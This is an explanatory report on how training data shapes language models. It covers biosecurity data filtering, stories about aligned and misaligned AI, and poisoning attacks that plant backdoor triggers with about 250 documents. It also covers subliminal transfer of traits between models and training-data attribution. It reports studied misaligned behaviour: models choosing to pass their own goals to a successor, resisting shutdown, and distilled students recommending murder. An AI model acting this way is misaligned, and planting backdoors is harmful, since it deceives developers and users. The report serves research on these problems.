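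A model can beat chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore kept only questions that three other models could not guess from the answers alone. In a harder version of the test, the model never saw the answers side by side, and the researchers compared the probability it gave to each one. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and had no apparent loss of ability in other subjects.

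Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. It worked about as well as filtering on unmodified models, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it. Training on the same articles did not change what the filtered models knew about the subject. This fits the idea that post-training tends to suppress knowledge that remains in the weights, while filtering leaves little to recover.

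That resistance is limited, since the 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think finding good text would be harder, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in their input. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the paper's abstract. A chatbot with a search tool could therefore look up much of what filtering kept it from learning. Circuit breaking did stop the models from using such information, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall. But no combination withstood further training and helpful passages together.

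The researchers expected teaching the models false biology to work better than filtering. They had a Claude model rewrite the papers with subtle errors in one version and blatant errors in another, then added the results to the midtraining text. Neither version clearly improved on filtering, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

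### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long article on farming because of one sentence about food poisoning or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology.

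A classifier first marked the tokens with medical content, such as all the words in "insert the catheter". In the milder method, these tokens stayed in the model's input, but the researchers excluded them from the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. In the stricter method, the researchers also replaced the tokens in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model, an unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the computing used to train it after document filtering, and less than a 7,000th after the stricter token filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

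The figure of 7,000 probably overstates the practical difference, because it measures how well the model predicts the kind of token that training had ignored. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering brought scores close to chance. The difference was clearer when the models wrote answers to health questions. A model trained with token filtering called bone cysts "a type of bacteria", while document filtering had a milder effect. Token filtering was also harder to reverse. Restoring the model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much further training as undoing a leading post-training method, compared with 1.5 times after document filtering.

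A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even after text on that subject has been filtered from its training data, though the result depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to recognise unfamiliar words, which is enough for refusing a whole subject. That would not help a developer who wanted the model to answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease, because the filtered models had trouble telling the two apart.

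### Adding stories about AI

Filtering training text seems to remove knowledge more reliably than tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues point to two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes left models less able to resist attempts to provoke harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works better on scientific facts because these are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model can learn a tendency such as rudeness without precise knowledge.

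Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about AI systems behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They call behaviour misaligned if it conflicts with what people want from the system, for example when an AI deceives its developers or avoids being shut down. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. For a second model, they removed documents that discussed AI or menacing machines such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining documents. For two more, they left the corpus intact and added synthetic documents equal to about 1% of it, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction in which an AI faced a dilemma. The AI chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

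The researchers then gave the models 4,174 dilemmas with two options each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or, secretly, its own. Claude had written the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The added documents covered only the situations in the article questions, so the textbook questions tested whether the effects carried over to new ones. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned option:

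| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad stories do harm is much weaker. Random choice would give 50%, so at 51% the model had no clear preference, and the bad stories made no difference on the textbook questions.

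The filter removed neutral as well as negative discussion of AI, so the fall from 45% to 31% does not prove that negative portrayals were responsible. Tice and colleagues also note that the filtered model's training text contained hardly any examples of AI in high-stakes situations, whether it behaved well or badly. The stories about well-behaved AI often showed it considering the misaligned option and rejecting it, which may explain why adding them worked better than removing discussion of AI.

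All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. With a system prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good stories chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained on bad stories now chose it less often than the unfiltered model, the opposite of what the theory predicts. One possible reason is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen more of it in its training data. Adding bad stories only late in training did increase misaligned choices, and the increase lasted through post-training.

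Good stories also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of base-model training. The finished assistant then chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model for a small fraction of the cost of training a new one. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

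These results show which options the models chose on a test, which is far from showing that they would behave well in use. The models were too weak to do long tasks with tools, and their post-training did not include reinforcement learning. Training on the good stories also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

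### A few hundred planted documents

Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of stories during pretraining, but much less text can be enough for a narrower effect. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a corpus to make a model misbehave, often only when a trigger phrase appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

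In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on text that included documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

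This may happen because training matches the model's predictions to how often each continuation follows a phrase. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, nearly all the examples of what follows it are gibberish, however much ordinary text the developer adds. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution.

Later training can weaken the effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually made the switch less frequent. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that behaviour planted in pretraining could survive clean post-training, and that the effect was stronger in larger models.

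Model size and how far training has progressed may matter more for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that both affected how sensitive models were to poisoned text. This doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents, because the study measured how much the bad documents worsened predictions on clean text, not whether a hidden trigger worked.

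### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Someone who finds a planted document can at least see the planted content, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) described a case in which the training text looks entirely innocent. The study used distillation, in which one model, the student, learns from the output of another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in Nature.

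In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model with no instruction about animals had no such effect, and neither did putting the first model's numbers in the prompt instead of training on them.

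More serious traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. The researchers trained another student on the misaligned teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, after removing wrong answers and anything suspicious. About 8% of this student's answers were misaligned, and some recommended murder.

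Cloud and colleagues proved that this can happen in any neural network if the teacher and student start with the same weights. A toy model shows why. Suppose the model multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results, and that learning a trait changes the teacher's weights by d = (3, 1). The student then trains on the teacher's output for an unrelated input, x = (1, 2). The teacher's output is higher than the student's by

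3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5

To close this gap, gradient descent changes the student's weights by η × 5 × (1, 2), or (0.5, 1) with a learning rate η of 0.1. Multiplying the two changes entry by entry and adding the products gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5. This is positive, so the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction, although the input had nothing to do with the trait. For any other input, the same calculation gives

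η × (d₁x₁ + d₂x₂)²

A square is never negative, so a small step cannot take the student in the opposite direction. If the two models started with different weights, the gap between their outputs would also reflect that difference, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

In the experiments, the trait generally passed only between copies of the same model. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared starting point is necessary, because only a student with the same internal structure can recover the trait from the patterns in the numbers.

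Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with an intermediate number of additional weights and vanished when they trained all the original weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

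Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found the effect without LoRA and between models that did not share starting weights. They trained thousands of students, mostly with 160 million weights, on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted a student as a clear success if it gave that animal a higher probability than every comparison student did:

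| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median rise in probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a starting point, but it can occur without one. The shared starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token instead of from finished text. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some pairs from different families.

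Tang and colleagues also found that a teacher's preference can alter how often it writes each number, and that these frequencies carry part of the signal. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in one family of models but only 5% to 36% in another, where most of the signal must lie elsewhere. Most of this research concerns favourite animals and similar preferences. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how more complex traits might pass between models.

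### What a summary of the data would leave out

A summary that lists sources and their proportions might mention the stories that Tice and colleagues added, because they made up 1% of the text, but it would be unlikely to mention 250 documents. Random sampling would probably miss them too. If someone had planted 250 documents among Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, an inspector who read a million at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them. However, 250 might not be enough to affect a model trained on that much text, since Souly and colleagues' largest corpus was less than a twentieth of the size of Olmo 3's.

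With subliminal learning, an inspector could read every document and still find nothing wrong. It would be more useful to know which model wrote the text, what that model was like, and whether the new model started from the same weights. A summary that mentions only "synthetic data" leaves out all three. This matters in practice because models wrote or rewrote much of Olmo 3's midtraining text.

Testing the finished model might not reveal what it learned either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student's answers can shift more towards a different trait than towards the teacher's, so a tester who looks only for the teacher's trait could miss the effect. Another option is to examine the weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies hidden traits from the change in the student's weights, without using the training data.

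### Predicting behaviour before training

Ideally, a developer would find out what a dataset will do before training on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning from a model's activations. They ran the original model on the training examples, recorded its activations at the end of each example, and averaged them. Then they added this average to the model's activations while it answered questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" If training on the data would make the model prefer pandas, adding the average should do the same without changing the weights.

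They tested the method on four datasets built to give a model a preference, with no visible reference to it. Searching for keywords and asking GPT-4o to inspect the data both found nothing. The table shows how often Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave each answer:

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
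| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The predictions for pandas and the UK were close. The method correctly predicted a rise for Reagan but greatly underestimated it. For New York, it predicted a small rise, but training almost eliminated the preference. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for the New York result. They tried adding the average activations at different strengths and reported the best result, which may make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice.

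The method takes much less computing time than training. The panda prediction took about 450 seconds on one chip, compared with about 2,500 for fine-tuning. As few as four examples were enough to predict that the preference for Reagan would rise. But every example in these datasets came from a biased source, and the researchers expect prediction to be harder when biased examples are mixed with ordinary ones. The tester also has to choose which questions to ask, so the method would miss a preference nobody thought to test. Because the method uses both the training examples and the model's activations, an outsider with only a summary of the data could not use it.

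## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training text

Investigators often want to know which of billions of training documents led a finished model to give a particular answer. Retraining the model without each suspect document would take far too much computation, so researchers have developed less demanding methods, known as training-data attribution. Some search the training text for the model's words, some compare its predictions with word counts, and some estimate how the model would have answered without a particular document.

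### Searching the corpus for matching passages

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training text. It searches the entire training text of the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 assistant, 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025).

Reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index called a suffix array. Suppose the corpus is "dogs chase cats and dogs chase mice". The index lists every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there:

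- and dogs chase mice
- cats and dogs chase mice
- chase cats and dogs chase mice
- chase mice
- dogs chase cats and dogs chase mice
- dogs chase mice
- mice

If an answer contains "dogs chase children", the tool finds where that phrase would fall in the list, which is between the two entries that start with "dogs". The longest match must be with one of these neighbours, and here it is "dogs chase". Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so a trillion entries take only about 40 steps.

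The tool repeats this search from each word of the answer and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Many of the remaining matches are common phrases, so it multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long passages and rare words. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance to the conversation. The user sees the answer with the matches highlighted, next to the documents. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the search takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of disk storage and no AI chips.

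When an OLMo model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, the tool found one of its calculation steps word for word in the post-training text. But Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is less cautious, and presents the matches for a short biography of the singer Celine Dion as a way to identify memorised content. One match, "performing at a young age and gained", could come from a biography of almost any singer, and the model might well have written it without having seen any particular one.

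The tool can also miss text that did contribute, because it finds only exact matches. If a model copies code but renames the variables, each new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this and found that OLMoTrace worked well on passages of seven tokens. On passages of more than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source.

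### Comparing predictions with word counts

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its corpus. In a July 2026 study, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Zachary Izzo measured how closely real models match those frequencies. He used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and counted continuations in their corpus with the same kind of index that OLMoTrace uses.

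For each context, Izzo calculated the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose that after "The engineer said that", the corpus has "he" with probability 0.7 and "she" with probability 0.3, while the model gives them 0.6 and 0.3 and spreads the other 0.1 over words that never occur there in the corpus. The differences are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.1. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

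The distance was at most 0.0056 for 20% of the contexts in a sample of roughly 84,000. Most contexts of even 20 tokens occur only once in a corpus, so Izzo included many shorter, more common ones. He also had to leave out every context that never occurs in the corpus, which would include most users' questions. The result therefore doesn't mean that word counts explain 20% of what a chatbot writes.

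The best matches were mainly templates and computer code, where the next token is nearly always the same. Many of the worst were contexts that occur only once or twice, such as "there are some pretty serious challenges, like". The corpus contains one continuation, but the model spreads its probability over many, which is reasonable because such a small count is a poor guide to what people might write.

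Other mismatches are harder to explain. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the largest model's predictions matched the counts less closely when the corpus contained a wider variety of continuations, with a correlation of 0.81. Izzo found that vectors of the same size as those entering the models' output matrix could fit the counts much better than the models did, so vector size did not prevent a closer match. Chance is not the main reason either, at least in the larger models, because two training runs with different starting weights and text order gave predictions closer to each other than to the counts.

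This method explains a prediction by the frequencies in the corpus, without singling out any document. It also covers only one token at a time, and Izzo acknowledges that extending the results to long answers would be difficult.

### Estimating the influence of one document

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model would change if its training text contained one more or one fewer copy of a document z:

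influence of z on f = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here f is a measurement of the model, such as its loss on a particular answer. The training gradient, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the document. The test gradient, ∇f, is how fast f would rise as each weight increases. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over the corpus curves around the current weights. Where it curves sharply, moving the weights would quickly raise the average loss, so one document can move them only a little. This is why the formula uses the inverse of H. With N documents in the corpus, multiplying the influence by 1/N gives the predicted change in f from adding a copy of the document, and multiplying it by −1/N gives the predicted change from removing it.

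The 100 sentences about engineers make a convenient example. Suppose a model has a single weight, the score of "he" minus the score of "she", and training has set it so that "he" has a probability of 0.7. The measurement is the loss when the next word is "she". The three factors are:

- The test gradient is 0.7, because raising the weight makes "she" less likely.
- The Hessian is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.
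- The training gradient is 0.7 for a sentence with "she" and −0.3 for one with "he".

The influence of one "she" sentence is therefore −0.7 × (1/0.21) × 0.7 = −2.33. Removing it should raise the loss by 2.33/100, or 0.0233. In such a small model, the true answer is easy to work out from the new counts:

| Sentences removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| One with "she" | +0.0233 | +0.0239 |
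| One with "he" | −0.0100 | −0.0101 |
| Twenty with "she" | +0.467 | +0.875 |

The formula is very accurate for removing one sentence but poor for removing 20, because it assumes that each removal has the same effect, whereas each "she" sentence matters more as fewer remain.

Real models create two further problems. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has found a single best set of weights. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that neural networks have many equally good sets, so the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian to make it invertible, but the formula then measures something slightly different.

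*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights, far larger than in earlier work. The researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, made the calculation feasible by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time and considering only the MLP weights. In one answer they studied, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the answer. One was an article about Israeli politics that contained the words "continue existing". For the largest model, the most influential texts included a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and another about a man close to death in a desert.

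No single text had much effect. In the largest model, few sequences had an influence above 0.1, which corresponds to making the whole answer about 11% more likely. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts together. They also found that a text had almost no influence if it contained the relevant phrases in the opposite order, which fits the reversal curse.

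Retraining the model to check the estimates would have taken too much computation, so the researchers compared the estimates with the effect of adjusting a finished model to fit a document while keeping it close to its original state. The estimates matched this effect reasonably well, but adjusting a finished model is not the same as leaving the document out of training from the start. The study also covered only pretraining. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) later extended the method to fine-tuned models.

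### Following influence through training

Newer methods avoid inverting the Hessian by following the training steps. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example an importance of 1, where 0 would mean leaving it out. They work backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a small change in each example's importance would alter the final result. The calculation keeps the same starting weights and text order, so it applies to one particular model, not to what the same training would produce on average.

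They tested the method by repeatedly retraining the model, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the examples. For a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the predictions put the retrained models in exactly the right order. Two leading older methods, including the one Grosse and colleagues used, did no better than guessing.

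This accuracy is expensive because each answer requires a separate calculation that costs three to five times as much as training the model. If the same ratio held for the larger Olmo 3, explaining a single answer would cost roughly $8 million to $14 million. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tried to share the calculation across 500 predictions by running it on combinations of them. With a tenth as many backward calculations, the correlation fell from 0.995 to 0.39.

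Another group of methods uses cheaper approximations of the training steps. Most of these assume the basic rule for changing the weights, although developers generally use a version of Adam called AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected this mismatch and compared the estimates with retraining. The ranges in the table cover different learning rates:

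| Study | Model and training | What the researchers removed | Rank correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion weights, fine-tuning | A random 1% of examples | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues, full calculation | 92 million weights, fine-tuning | A random 1% of examples | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues, a tenth of the calculations | Same | Same | 0.39 |
| Deng and colleagues, basic rule | GPT-2, further pretraining | One example from one step | 0.37 to 0.48 |
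| Deng and colleagues, AdamW | Same | Same | 0.73 to 0.84 |
| Deng and colleagues, basic rule | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | One example from one step | 0.16 to 0.33 |
| Deng and colleagues, AdamW | Same | Same | 0.28 to 0.67 |

None of these language-model tests covers pretraining from the start, although models see most of their text during pretraining. Pretraining is likely to be harder to trace, because Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of later training steps. The smaller Olmo 3 model trained for about 1.4 million steps, with a peak learning rate three times the highest in their GPT-2 experiments.

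A document's influence can also change during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to learn the features of various animals and plants. The example "dog" first helped it learn about "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" hindered its learning about "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" confirmed the pattern. A single score for a document can therefore hide two opposite effects.

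Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured each training example's influence throughout pretraining by how much closer it brought the weights to their final values. If a weight ends at 10 and an example moves it from 4 to 5, the squared distance falls from 36 to 25, so the example contributes 11. Across 18 Pythia training runs, literary text contributed more early on, and text about science and computing contributed more later. In one model, about 8% to 10% of examples near the end of training moved the weights away from their final values.

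The researchers estimated these contributions from saved checkpoints. In the smallest model, the estimates had a correlation of 0.62 with exact values early in training and 0.95 late in training. The shortcut therefore works fairly well, but these correlations don't show what would happen if a developer removed the text. The measure also isn't tied to any particular behaviour, so researchers couldn't use it to explain why a model gave one bad answer.

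### Do the scores predict what removal would do?

Ilyas and Engstrom give the best evidence that influence scores can predict how removing training documents changes a model, but the effect of removing a small random sample is easier to predict than the effect of removing the highest-scoring documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

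The scores still contained useful information, but they mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues corrected for this and discouraged the model from learning particular groups of tokens instead of whole documents, which had been too coarse a unit. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

Adding up scores can also understate the combined influence of several documents. If two documents state the same obscure fact, removing either one may make little difference, while removing both erases the fact. Each document would have a low score, so their total would be low too.

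### Is one document ever responsible?

Most behaviour probably can't be traced to a single training text. In the example of the engineers, all 30 "she" sentences have exactly the same influence, so it would be arbitrary to single one out. Grosse and colleagues found uneven influence in a model with 22 billion weights, where the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer. But they had scanned millions of sequences, so the top 1% still included tens of thousands.

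Memorised lyrics and planted triggers, by contrast, come from a small set of nearly identical documents that an investigator could reasonably call the source. Facts fall in between. Chang and colleagues, cited by Nishida and colleagues, found that the most influential texts for a fact do not always state it, although this mismatch shrinks in larger models. A search for documents that support an answer can therefore give different results from a search for the documents that taught it to the model.

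Matlin and colleagues think attribution should identify kinds of text instead of individual documents. They set a demanding standard for calling it useful. It should reveal a property of the text that developers can test, and selecting new text by that property should work better than cheaper methods at the same total cost, including the cost of discovering the property. Their November 2026 paper reports no new experiments, and its standard is meant for developers choosing pretraining text. An investigator may get more use from the way it separates five questions:

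| Question | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which text contributed? | Estimates that specify the change they predict | Whether the text would be useful in later training |
| What might explain this? | A reading of the text that compares rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that pattern |
| Does the pattern predict new results? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | What changing the training text would do |
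| Does changing the text help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation was right, or would hold elsewhere |
| How does the text shape the model's calculations? | A separately tested account of the model's internal workings | Which text to choose in future |

An influence score on its own addresses only the first question. Coalson and colleagues went further by changing the training and measuring the result. But Matlin and colleagues point out that the experiment covered only one corpus, and that a low-compute token classifier like Rathi and Radford's might have done as well.

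### Why outsiders can trace so few models

All these methods require the training text. Beyond that, OLMoTrace needs only the model's answer. Comparing predictions with word counts requires the model's probabilities, and influence functions require the weights. Methods that follow a model through training need even more. Nishida and colleagues used 154 checkpoints from each run and a record of which text the model was trained on between checkpoints.

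Outsiders can get all of this for Pythia and OLMo 2. For most open-weight models, they have the weights but not the corpus. They could search a public collection of web pages instead, but a match wouldn't show that the developer had trained on that passage. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they have neither the weights nor the corpus. Grosse and colleagues could study models with 52 billion weights because many of them worked at Anthropic, which had built the models and held the training text.

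A company could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own training data and let the public use it, without releasing the weights or the full data. Liu and colleagues say the tool would work for any model whose provider has all the training data. They also warn that it makes copyrighted, personal and toxic text in the data easier to find, which gives companies a reason not to offer it.

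## Why trained weights are hard to read

Outsiders usually cannot get the weights of the leading models. Having the weights would only partly help, because even the people who trained these models cannot understand them just by reading the weights. Researchers have built tools that partly explain how a model produces its answers, but nearly all of these tools require running the model on text and recording its activations.

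### Numbers without names

A programmer might name a variable "shipping_cost" and add a comment explaining why Norway is an exception. In a weights file, only whole matrices have names, such as the first MLP matrix of layer 12. A single weight has only a row, a column and a value, with no record of which texts shaped it.

A weight's row and column numbers don't show what it does, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. The MLP adds up its neurons' contributions, so swapping two neurons, along with their keys and values, doesn't change the output for any input. Three neurons can be arranged in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equivalent orders. For 4,096 neurons, the number of orders has about 13,000 digits, and the neurons in every layer can be rearranged this way.

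*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) lists other changes that don't affect the model's output, such as adding the same constant to every score before softmax. In an MLP that zeroes negative entries, doubling a neuron's key and halving its value has no effect either.

Two models could therefore compute exactly the same function from files that look unrelated. To compare models trained from different starting weights, researchers first have to match the neurons in one to those in the other. They can usually skip this step when comparing a model with its fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning normally leaves each neuron where it was. Reordering neurons means that a weight's position gives no clue to its purpose, but it isn't what makes a single model hard to understand, since one order is as good as another.

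### One behaviour, many weights

Changing a single weight usually does almost nothing, so an investigator usually can't trace a behaviour to one weight. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual MLP weights to zero and measured the change in loss. In a Pythia model with 70 million weights, each weight they sampled changed the average loss by less than 0.0001.

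Even a simple piece of grammar involves many weights. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account for nearly all of its ability to match verbs to subjects in sentences like this. These are a tiny share of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, but each has 12,288 weights of its own, so together they have about 2.5 million.

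*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong also usually takes changes to many neurons. Even the edit that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris changed nearly all of the 10 million or so weights in one matrix by small amounts.

### How features overlap

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

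Suppose a model has only two activations but needs to keep track of three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- citation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dialogue: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a passage contains several of these features, the model adds their vectors. A later layer checks for one feature by multiplying each entry of the activations by the matching entry of that feature's vector and adding the products. If the sum is negative, the layer sets it to zero.

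| What the passage contains | Activations | Result for Korean text | Result for citation | Result for dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text and citation | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when one feature occurs at a time, less well with two, and not at all with all three. It is useful if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most pairs of subjects in a large corpus. However, neither activation represents a single feature. The first one changes with all three features, so any weight that multiplies it affects how the model handles all three.

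A complete list of a model's features would not make the weights easy to read either. In the example, multiplying the vectors for Korean text and citation gives −0.5, so a layer that checks for Korean text also has a connection of −0.5 from citation, although the model has no use for it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection in the weights. Anthropic researchers had already found that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Knowing which features occur together helps identify the connections that matter, but the weights file doesn't contain that information.

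### The same weight on different inputs

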